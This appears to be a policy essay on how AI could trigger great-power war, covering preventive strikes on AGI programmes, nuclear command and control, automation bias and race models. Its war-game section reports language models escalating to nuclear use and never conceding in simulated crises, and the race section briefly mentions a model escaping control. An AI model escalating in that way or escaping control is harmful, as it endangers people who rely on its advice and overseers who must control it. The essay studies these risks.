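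| Whether conflict is coming anyway | The rival will attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger | The two can live with each other |

The pressure to attack is greatest when a government holds several of these beliefs at once. A government that expects to lose power permanently may still hold back if it thinks a strike would fail. It also has no reason to strike a rival it does not fear, even if the strike would easily succeed.

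Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The worked example suggests a reason, since when A expects nothing next year, it gains from war only if its chance of winning today is above 55 percent. A state that already has AGI might well be that strong, but one about to be overtaken might not be. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, which can include action short of war, rather than preventive wars.

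Clark infers from the framework that if leaders are more likely to attack when they believe in very powerful AI, officials who explain the technology's potential to them may also increase the danger. He still thinks most people would prefer informed leaders, but he does not consider the question settled.

Burdette, Karl Mueller and two colleagues at RAND reached a similar conclusion in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. Because these overlapping judgements come from one institution, they should count for less than independent findings. Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at the low end of expert opinion and Dan Hendrycks at the high end. Hendrycks co-authored MAIM, a proposal for states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

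### What happened with nuclear programmes

The closest historical parallel is how states responded when rivals tried to build nuclear weapons. After 1945 the United States had a nuclear monopoly that it expected to lose, roughly like the first state with AGI in RAND's more worrying case. Some American officers and politicians called for an attack on the Soviet Union before it could build a large arsenal. NSC 68, a secret policy paper prepared for President Truman in 1950, rejected the idea on the grounds that an atomic attack was unlikely to make the Soviet Union surrender and that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant.

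The Kennedy administration studied ways to stop China's nuclear programme and in 1963 sounded out Soviet leaders about doing so, but they showed no interest. A State Department study argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify a risky attack. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb the following month.

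In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid backfired, because Saddam Hussein responded with a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb. Iraq's scientists still had their knowledge, and they turned to enriching uranium at other sites. War and international inspections ended that effort in the 1990s.

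*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. Governments were more likely to do either when they had fought the other country before, when that country was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. Actual attacks were rare, and many came during wars already under way, including the Second World War, the Iran–Iraq War and the Gulf War of 1991.

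All three conditions fit the US view of China in 1964, yet the United States did not attack. They also largely fit its view of China today. The conditions may therefore be better at explaining why governments consider an attack than at predicting which governments will launch one.

Past cases give mixed evidence about whether a state would attack a rival's AI programme. States do attack rivals' programmes that they fear, as Israel and the United States did again when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But neither Iraq in 1981 nor Iran in 2025 could retaliate with nuclear weapons, as China and the United States both could. The American debates about whether to attack the Soviet Union are a closer comparison, but two decisions not to attack are too few to show that leaders would always hold back, especially if they thought the new technology would leave them helpless.

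### Would AI give a sudden and lasting lead?

A state has the strongest case for attacking a rival if the first state to build AGI would get far ahead and stay there. This could happen if better models sped up work on their successors, so that a small lead grew into a large one. Patell and Guest take this possibility seriously but doubt that it would produce a decisive strategic advantage. The leader would also have to reduce the damage it expected from retaliation to a tolerable level, which would require many difficult technologies to work together.

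The 2025 collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania contains sharply different views on this question. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time. They argue that a state that did get ahead would not know how large its lead was or how long it would last, which would discourage it from dramatic moves. In his own chapter, Fearon adds that ideas do not become military power by themselves. An AI system might design an excellent drone swarm, but people would still have to build factories, train units and settle thousands of disputes about how to use it.

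Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, is much less reassured. In his chapter of the RAND collection, he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, whereas the nuclear powers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and talk to each other. But Brundage also thinks AI companies are poor at protecting their models from foreign spies, so other states would not be far behind. Knowing this should make a leader less worried about a permanent loss of power, but a leader who didn't know it might think a rival's short lead was irreversible.

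The speed of a shift in power matters because a gradual shift gives two rivals time to adjust their bargain. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks armies and economies would need more than a few years after that to absorb it. Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years. On these timetables, a lagging state would have many chances to respond before it was in serious danger.

Kreps nevertheless thinks the long wait is the greatest danger. Governments can count missile silos by satellite, but they cannot easily assess the code, data and private computing clusters behind a rival's progress in AI. Governments that can't tell how strong a rival is may assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly did between 1945 and 1962. She therefore favours faster progress, as long as it is open enough for governments to track using published tests and the scale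 of training runs.

Openness is a good answer to the problem of private information, but it only partly solves the commitment problem. It would reduce the pressure to attack if it showed that a rival's lead was small, but if it showed that the rival was about to gain an overwhelming lead, it would raise *q* in the example towards 1 and make an attack more tempting. Kreps also admits that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening its programme while its rival's stays secret.

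### Could a strike take the lead away?

Mueller, in the RAND collection, lists possible targets: laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models and the people who build them. The means of attack include missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, nearly all of which are familiar from campaigns against nuclear programmes. The number of targets would make an attack difficult. American AI development is spread across many companies and sites, and Mueller thinks crippling it with bombs or missiles would take much more than a few limited strikes. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

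The supply of advanced chips is more concentrated. It depends heavily on TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan, and on ASML, a Dutch company whose machines are used to make the chips. Destroying a chip factory would slow future growth but leave the chips already in data centres untouched. It would also hurt every country that bought from it, possibly including the attacker.

Knowledge is harder to destroy than hardware. A state could bomb a data centre and find that copies of the model survived elsewhere, along with the people who knew how to train another. An attack that delayed a rival by a year might be worthwhile if the attacker could use the year to get ahead, but it would also give the rival a strong reason to retaliate and to rebuild in secret. Iraq pursued nuclear weapons in secret after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981.

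The attacker would also need to know when to strike. An early attack might start a war over a programme that was going to fail, but if the attacker waited for proof, the rival might already have moved its best models or begun to use them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely ever to be reliable enough to justify war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

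Chinese leaders might also not want to attack. Mueller suggests they could let American companies do the expensive pioneering research, steal or copy the results, and rely on China's ability to put the technology to use. Bombing those companies would destroy the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

### Would nuclear weapons deter an attack?

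Nuclear weapons weaken the argument for a preventive attack in two ways. First, they increase the losses an attacker can expect. In the worked example, even if A expects to get nothing next year, it gains from war only if its losses from fighting are below 0.6, and losing several cities would be far worse than that. Second, they make falling behind less dangerous, because a weaker state that has them can still protect its most important interests.

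Fearon's chapter in the RAND collection concentrates on the second point. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has not been able to stop North Korea's weapons programme, despite a huge advantage in economic and conventional military strength. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The stronger side does not necessarily win, because the weaker one may care more about the outcome. If AGI does not change this, getting it second would put China or the United States at a disadvantage but would not leave either at the other's mercy.

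For AGI to undermine nuclear deterrence, a state would have to use it to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or build an almost perfect defence against them. Fearon considers both unlikely. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads, and thousands of steps would have to work the first time, with no realistic way to test them together. The defender could make this harder with decoys and random movements. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop every weapon, because the rival could smuggle bombs into the state's cities or send them into its ports on underwater drones.

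Fearon calls several of these judgements guesses. He accepts that his argument would fail if an AI could control most people's minds, though he thinks such an AI fanciful. His argument concerns conquest and other threats to vital interests, so AI could still help a state to seize territory that its rival cared less about, and better targeting might help China to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. These possibilities give a rival some reason to fear falling behind, but much less than the prospect of total defeat would.

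Leaders may not share Fearon's assessment. Mueller stresses that deterrence depends on what they believe, and he cites Japan, which in 1941 started a disastrous war because it thought its position would only get worse. Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel the same way. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) describe an all-out race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage as a serious danger in itself. They propose that the United States prepare to ride out a rival's gains instead.

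Nuclear threats are also less credible against small attacks. A government could not bomb American data centres anonymously, but it might hope to hide a cyberattack or sabotage. Mueller points out that such attacks can cost very little, so a state may try one even if it will probably fail. The threat of equal damage might not deter it either, since a state that was losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI programme in exchange for damage to the leader's. A hidden attack would probably delay the leader less than bombing, but it could still start a war if the victim traced it and retaliated.

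## How could military AI turn a crisis into a great-power war?

Great powers could also end up at war without anyone planning to attack a rival's AI programme. Suppose American and Chinese ships confront each other near Taiwan, and both sides use AI to track each other's forces, pick targets and advise commanders. AI could leave leaders less time to think, or automated systems on the two sides could react to each other before people step in. Leaders could trust a false warning or bad advice. One side could also come to fear that the other can find and destroy its nuclear forces.

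### Nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications that a state uses to order, carry out or withhold a nuclear strike. In the United States, satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars then track the missile. Officers judge whether the attack is real and brief the president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine could take much less. The president might therefore have only a few minutes to decide whether to launch before the first warheads land.

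Militaries could use AI at almost every step leading to a launch decision. Analysts generally tolerate it where people can easily catch its mistakes, and grow more wary as its output gets closer to the decision itself.

| Task | What AI might do | What could go wrong | Usual view among analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep and network defence | Predict failing parts; spot intruders | Faults or intrusions go unnoticed | Tolerable with ordinary testing |
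| Warning | Combine satellite and radar data | A false alarm or a missed attack | Tolerable as an aid, if people can check it against independent sensors |
| Planning and advice | Summarise intelligence; list options | Skewed options that look authoritative | Disputed |
| Launch decision | Order an attack | An error nobody can undo | Unacceptable to almost everyone |

FAS recommends that approval rules for systems close to nuclear weapons become stricter as the risk rises, and that these systems undergo independent review and tests of how people actually use them. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a president who makes the final decision may still depend on AI for all his information about an attack.

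The nearest thing to an automated launch system is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes how it was meant to work. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, a small crew in a bunker would gain the authority to launch. One purpose was to calm Soviet leaders, who could wait out a doubtful warning if they knew that retaliation would follow a real attack. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

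### Less time to decide

AI can shorten the time between spotting a target and striking it from hours to minutes. A commander who expects to be struck that quickly has a reason to fire first, or to let junior officers fire without asking. Leaders then lose the chance to consult advisers, call the other government or wait for better information. Fighting that a day's delay might have stopped could spread while both governments were still finding out how it began.

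AI could also give leaders more time to decide. A program that checked a missile warning in ten seconds instead of three minutes would give a president longer to think. The danger is that states will use the saved time to attack sooner, which each side may feel forced to do if it believes the other will.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine how smaller wars might draw in great powers. They credit careful management, which sometimes barely succeeded, for the fact that no Cold War proxy war became a direct war between the superpowers. The superpowers could talk to each other, had hours to decide, kept some distance from the forces they backed, and recognised each other's nuclear red lines. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to shorten the time for decisions and make that distance harder to keep.

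For any one small war, Kempkey and colleagues' model multiplies three chances: that great powers join on opposite sides, that the fighting then escalates, and that attempts to calm it fail. To take invented numbers, if each chance were 10 percent, a small war would lead to a great-power war one time in 1,000. If AI raised each chance to 15 percent, the risk would more than triple, to about 3.4 in 1,000. Kempkey and colleagues judge only the direction of AI's effect, saying it is "somewhat likely" to raise the risk, and they note that AI tools for managing crises could limit the increase.

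### Machines that react to each other

Dafoe warns of a "flash war", which would be a military version of the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. Automated trading helped drive American share prices down by several percent within minutes that day. A five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall, and prices mostly recovered that afternoon, but a flash war would have no exchange to order such a pause.

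A war might begin when a drone boat jams a rival's sensors. The rival's software treats the jamming as the start of an attack and fires, and nearby systems on both sides defend themselves. By the time officers understand what is happening, both sides have lost ships, and each has records suggesting that the other started it. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a war game with human players in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation.

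However, governments have contained small clashes before. In 2001, a Chinese fighter pilot died when his aircraft collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and the two governments negotiated the release of the American crew within two weeks. In March 2023, a Russian jet hit the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea. The drone crashed, but the incident did not escalate. A state may find it easier to overlook losing a drone than losing a crew.

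A flash war would therefore have to do great damage before anyone could stop it, or hit something unusually sensitive. The second is easier to imagine. Some satellites and radars serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an automated attack on a conventional target could look like an attempt to blind the other side before a nuclear strike.

### False warnings and misplaced trust

Nuclear warning systems have failed before. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off and missile crews went on alert. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

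On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radars had detected no missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches. Petrov's superiors would still have had to act on an alarm, so it is not certain that he alone prevented a war.

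A well-designed program could also have compared the satellite data with the radar data. Petrov's other two reasons would have been harder to automate, because they came from a general understanding of war and of how new equipment fails. An AI warning system would also have to be trained on simulations, since no country has recorded a real nuclear missile attack. It might pass every test and still fail on an unusual pattern of sunlight.

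People do not always question machines as Petrov did. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the operators' training had taught them to trust the software. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) describes an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, while those with the least knowledge tended to distrust it. Senior officials may well have a little knowledge of AI, but a survey of the public is weak evidence about how they would behave in a crisis.

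### War games with language models

Researchers have begun testing how large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, behave in simulated crises. In an early experiment, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one model at a time play eight invented countries over 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). They ran five models through three scenarios, ten times each.

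All five models escalated early, and all built up their armed forces even when the scenario began without a conflict. The four models with safety training chose nuclear escalation in about 0.2 percent of actions or less, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose it. A version of GPT-4 without that training chose it in about 7 percent of actions.

These tendencies depend partly on how people set the models up. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the average escalation score by up to 48 percent, and telling it to think about de-escalation cut the score by 57 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. But if fewer than 50 words of instruction can make a model escalate less, a few careless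 words could probably make it escalate more.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate test in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. In every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, and the action did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

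At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which would hit the enemy's homeland, in 76 percent. After a nuclear alert, threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Deadlines also seemed to encourage the use of nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline, although the scenarios also differed.

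Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but a model deliberately chose it in only one. In the other two, a rule that simulated accidents turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into an all-out attack. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that this rule could only make actions more extreme and that it took effect 46 times. The post also objects that the game tended to reward aggression with victory.

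Nobody appears to have repeated Payne's tournament. The closest comparison is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. The study put 151 written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, and threats and use together made up between 8 and 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. The highest and lowest rates both came from Chinese models.

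Jensen and colleagues' figure of under 2 percent is closer to Payne's 95 percent than it looks, because the first is a share of single answers and the second is a share of whole games. An average game had about 16 turns, or roughly 31 moves by the two players. If each move had a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, nearly half of games that long would include at least one. If the chance were 10 percent, 96 percent would. The models in Payne's games still seem to have been more willing to use nuclear weapons, perhaps because each had an opponent that kept escalating.

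Inconsistent advice may be as serious a problem for a government as aggressive advice. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose the threat or use of nuclear weapons in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, which might reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

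### Do simulated leaders behave like real ones?

Few studies compare models with people in the same game. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play an American government facing a crisis with China in the Taiwan Strait. They then asked three OpenAI models to simulate such teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let an AI weapon pick targets.

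The advisers in the simulated discussions agreed too readily, and the results hardly changed when Lamparth and colleagues described all of them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A real cabinet with such members would surely behave differently. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether Payne's models were quicker to use nuclear weapons than people would have been.

Other evidence suggests that people show restraint. Reid Pauly studied records of American Cold War war games in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) and found that the officials and experts who played them were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since 1945. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but he also warns that human restraint may be weaker than it looks because it has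 rarely been severely tested.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models are evidence of how the models behave but provide very little evidence of how human leaders would. They plausibly attribute the escalation to the models' training on published writing about nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve at length but has much less on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and keep their doubts private.

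The experiments are therefore poor forecasts of what a president would do. They are better evidence of the advice he might receive if his staff relied on a similar model without testing it. Even then, a staff officer would normally ask follow-up questions and could reject the answer. The companies have also since replaced all three models Payne tested with newer ones.

### Could AI find hidden nuclear forces?

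Second-strike capability depends mainly on hiding missiles or protecting them. Submarines hide in the ocean, mobile launchers move between forests, tunnels and garages, and silos shield missiles with concrete and steel. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's warning about better tracking of submarines and mobile missiles is part of a long dispute over whether these methods will keep working.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that nuclear forces are becoming harder to protect, because accurate warheads have made silos easier to destroy and better sensors have made mobile forces easier to find. They calculate, for example, that radar satellites and high-flying drones could watch most of North Korea's roads. AI could make mobile forces even easier to find by searching far more images than human analysts can, learning where launchers usually hide, and combining faint signals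 from many underwater sensors.

North Korea is much smaller than Russia or China, however, and software can't recover a signal that no sensor picked up. Modern submarines are very quiet and patrol vast areas. A state can also use decoys, dig deeper tunnels, or add silos. An attacker would have to hit every silo, even those that might be empty, and China has built about 300 new ones in its northern deserts. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI may help the side that is hiding more than the side searching for it, because it can generate false signals to fool the searching side's AI.

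Arithmetic supports Fearon's doubt that a first strike could destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons at once. Suppose an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers. On average five would survive, and if the outcomes were independent, the chance of destroying all 100 would be about 0.6 percent. At 99 percent per launcher, that chance would rise to 37 percent, still leaving a 63 percent chance that at least one launcher survived and could strike the attacker's cities. The calculation would change if the attacker broke into the network used to direct the launchers' movements, because it might then locate all of them at once.

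The published evidence seems to favour the hiders among the largest nuclear powers, especially at sea. But even a small chance of losing its deterrent may frighten a government, though its rival would want near certainty before attacking. Geist and Andrew Lohn point out in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that such fears can be destabilising even if the technology doesn't work.

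A state that fears a first strike could disperse its launchers early in a crisis, authorise local commanders to fire, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. The Pentagon says China is moving towards the third of these, though American missile defences and precise conventional weapons give it reasons to do so even without AI. Each precaution makes a deliberate first strike less likely to succeed, but also makes a false alarm like those of 1979 and 1983 more dangerous.

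### What the armed forces use now

The United States has disclosed the most about its military use of AI. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse drone video, has grown into a system that commanders use to identify and choose targets. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), xAI has agreed to let the military use its model Grok in classified systems. General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded American nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would help leaders decide but must never decide for them.

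China said in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon. The Pentagon's annual reports on China's armed forces describe plans to use AI and big data to find weak points in American operations, though the Pentagon is China's rival and has a budget to justify. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama model to gather intelligence and support decisions, but a research paper doesn't show that any unit uses the tool.

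Russia's defence ministry set up a department for AI in 2022, and Russian forces have used drones with some automatic target recognition in Ukraine. There is little reliable information about AI in Russia's nuclear command. No public evidence shows that any of the three countries lets an AI system order a nuclear launch. The publicly known uses are mostly in intelligence, targeting and office work, and they could speed up decisions or mislead commanders long before anyone considered using a nuclear weapon.

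### How AI could steady a crisis

People have made dangerous errors that better machines might have prevented. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Even a simple program that compared radar tracks with announced launches might have prevented the alarm.

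Better intelligence could also correct dangerous beliefs. In 1962, some of Kennedy's advisers, unaware that Soviet forces in Cuba already had tactical nuclear weapons, urged him to invade. An AI system that found such weapons, or showed that a rival was not preparing to attack, could strengthen the case for waiting. Panda and Reddie see a more modest role for AI before a crisis, building richer war games for human players and helping them think through how an adversary might respond.

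The LessWrong critic suggests giving an AI system the power to veto a nuclear escalation but never to start one. This would remove the danger of a machine starting a war, but an enemy that could hack or deceive the system might stop a country from retaliating, a risk few nuclear powers would accept. A system that could only recommend delay would be easier to adopt, but it would help only if leaders followed its recommendation.

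Better intelligence would calm the side that has it more than its rival. Images showing that a rival's mobile missiles are still in their garages would reassure the government that sees them, but the rival would know that the same images could be used to target the missiles.

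## Why might one country's caution not be enough?

Supporters of international coordination doubt that a government worried about either danger could do enough by slowing its own AI programme. They point out that AI failures can harm people in countries that had no part in causing them, as the Medicare breach did on a small scale. Caution also takes time, so a country that tests its systems for longer may lose its lead to one that doesn't. In their view, each government therefore weighs the risk to itself against the benefits of leading, and ignores most of the harm a failure would do abroad. If all governments decide this way, each takes more risk than they would accept if they decided together.

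The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a cautious country loses its lead. Competition often rewards safety when customers would suffer from a failure, which is why car makers advertise their crash-test results. It gives much less reason to take precautions that mainly protect outsiders, but some of those are easy to take anyway. The Scientific Panel's simpler reading of the Hugging Face attack is that basic cybersecurity would have prevented it, and any country can adopt that without a treaty. The case for coordination is strongest for precautions that require a large sacrifice, such as holding back a powerful model for a year.

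### A worked example

Suppose two countries, A and B, must each choose between restraint and racing. If both show restraint, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race, each gets 5. But if either races, there is a probability *d* of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The table shows what A can expect.

| A's choice | *d* = 0.1, B restrained | *d* = 0.1, B racing | *d* = 0.5, B restrained | *d* = 0.5, B racing |
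|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 6 | 1.8 | 6 | 1 |
| Racing | 9 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

When *d* is 0.1, A does better by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 4.5 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back. If A alone switches from restraint to racing, it gains 3 and B loses 4.2, so together they are worse off. A third country with no AI programme would also suffer the disaster, but it would have no chance of winning the prize.

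A country that races alone has an expected payoff of 10 × (1 − *d*), which falls below 6 once *d* is above 0.4. Restraint is then the best reply to restraint, but racing is still the best reply to racing. The countries face an assurance problem, in which each would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. For restraint to be A's better choice, A must be more than 60 percent sure of B's restraint when *d* = 0.5, but 14 percent is enough when *d* = 0.8.

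Caution works only if both countries believe in the danger. If A thinks *d* is 0.5 but B thinks it is 0.1, B will race, and A's best reply is to race too. The same happens if B privately agrees with A but A doesn't know it. Evidence about loss of control can therefore change a race only if both governments accept it and each knows that the other does. A warning from an American company might not persuade Beijing, which could suspect a trick to slow China down.

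The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger, so A's restraint does nothing to prevent a disaster once B is racing. If a second racer made disaster more likely, A might do better to hold back alone. With only B racing and a 50 percent chance of disaster, A gets 1 by holding back. A would get less than that by racing too if doing so raised the chance above 80 percent.

### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

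Countries can also choose how many precautions to take, not just whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

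The danger also depends on how much the teams mind losing to each other, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity and assume to be the same for every team. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They solve for a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The table applies the paper's formulas to a maximum capability of 2.

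| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and in these examples more teams make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, knowledge also increases the danger. When two teams know nothing about their capabilities, the extra risk from a small cut in safety outweighs the improved chance of winning. When all capabilities are public, the team in second place knows how much safety it must give up to overtake the leader. The leader then cuts its own precautions until overtaking it is no longer worth the risk. At an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, while one ahead by 1 or more takes every precaution.

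There is an exception when enmity is low and capability matters little. With two teams, a maximum capability of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent if all capabilities are public and 78 percent if each team knows only its own. The chance is still lowest, at 50 percent, if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own.

These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure enmity or capability on such scales. But AI companies now publish test results for their systems, so they are probably closer to the table's last column than its first. This is a problem for Kreps's argument that openness would reassure governments that might otherwise assume the worst about a rival's progress. However, the information in the model is about capability. Rivals who could see each other's precautions might agree on stricter ones, which Armstrong and colleagues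 suggest as a way out of the equilibrium.

### RAND's two studies

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a more general version of the worked example. Two identical countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one will build AGI. The winner gets *A* and the loser gets *B*, which is smaller but still positive because the loser can adopt the technology later. If only one country accelerates, the other wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or great-power instability.

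The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. Here 0.5 − *x* is how much a country improves its chance of winning by accelerating alone, and *A* − *B* is how much better it is to win than to lose. If *c* is above this threshold, the countries can sustain mutual restraint as long as each trusts the other. The threshold is 12 if *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3. If accelerating alone hardly helped, with *x* at 0.45, it would fall to 3.

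The conclusion that a single country's caution achieves nothing depends largely on the assumption that both countries suffer the harm *c* whenever either accelerates, even if the careful one builds AGI first. If they suffered it only when an accelerating country won, restraint in the same example would become the best reply even to a racing rival once *c* was above 40, because the careful country would have a 30 percent chance of winning and preventing the harm. Whether one country's caution is worthwhile therefore depends partly on whether the danger comes from the winning system or from the race itself. Loss of control could come from either, since a losing country's model can also escape.

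Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. If one side accelerates, the other can punish it by accelerating from then on. This threat can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if mutual restraint pays better in the meantime than mutual racing. Restraint may not pay better, since faster progress brings products to market sooner. The first condition suggests that an agreement would be easier to keep while AGI seems distant than once each side thinks the next round may be the last.

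Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments judge the risks and rewards in the same way and control what their companies do, and they say later work should change these assumptions. They also note that the United States may care more about building the most advanced models and China more about putting AI to wide use, in which case they are not in quite the same race.

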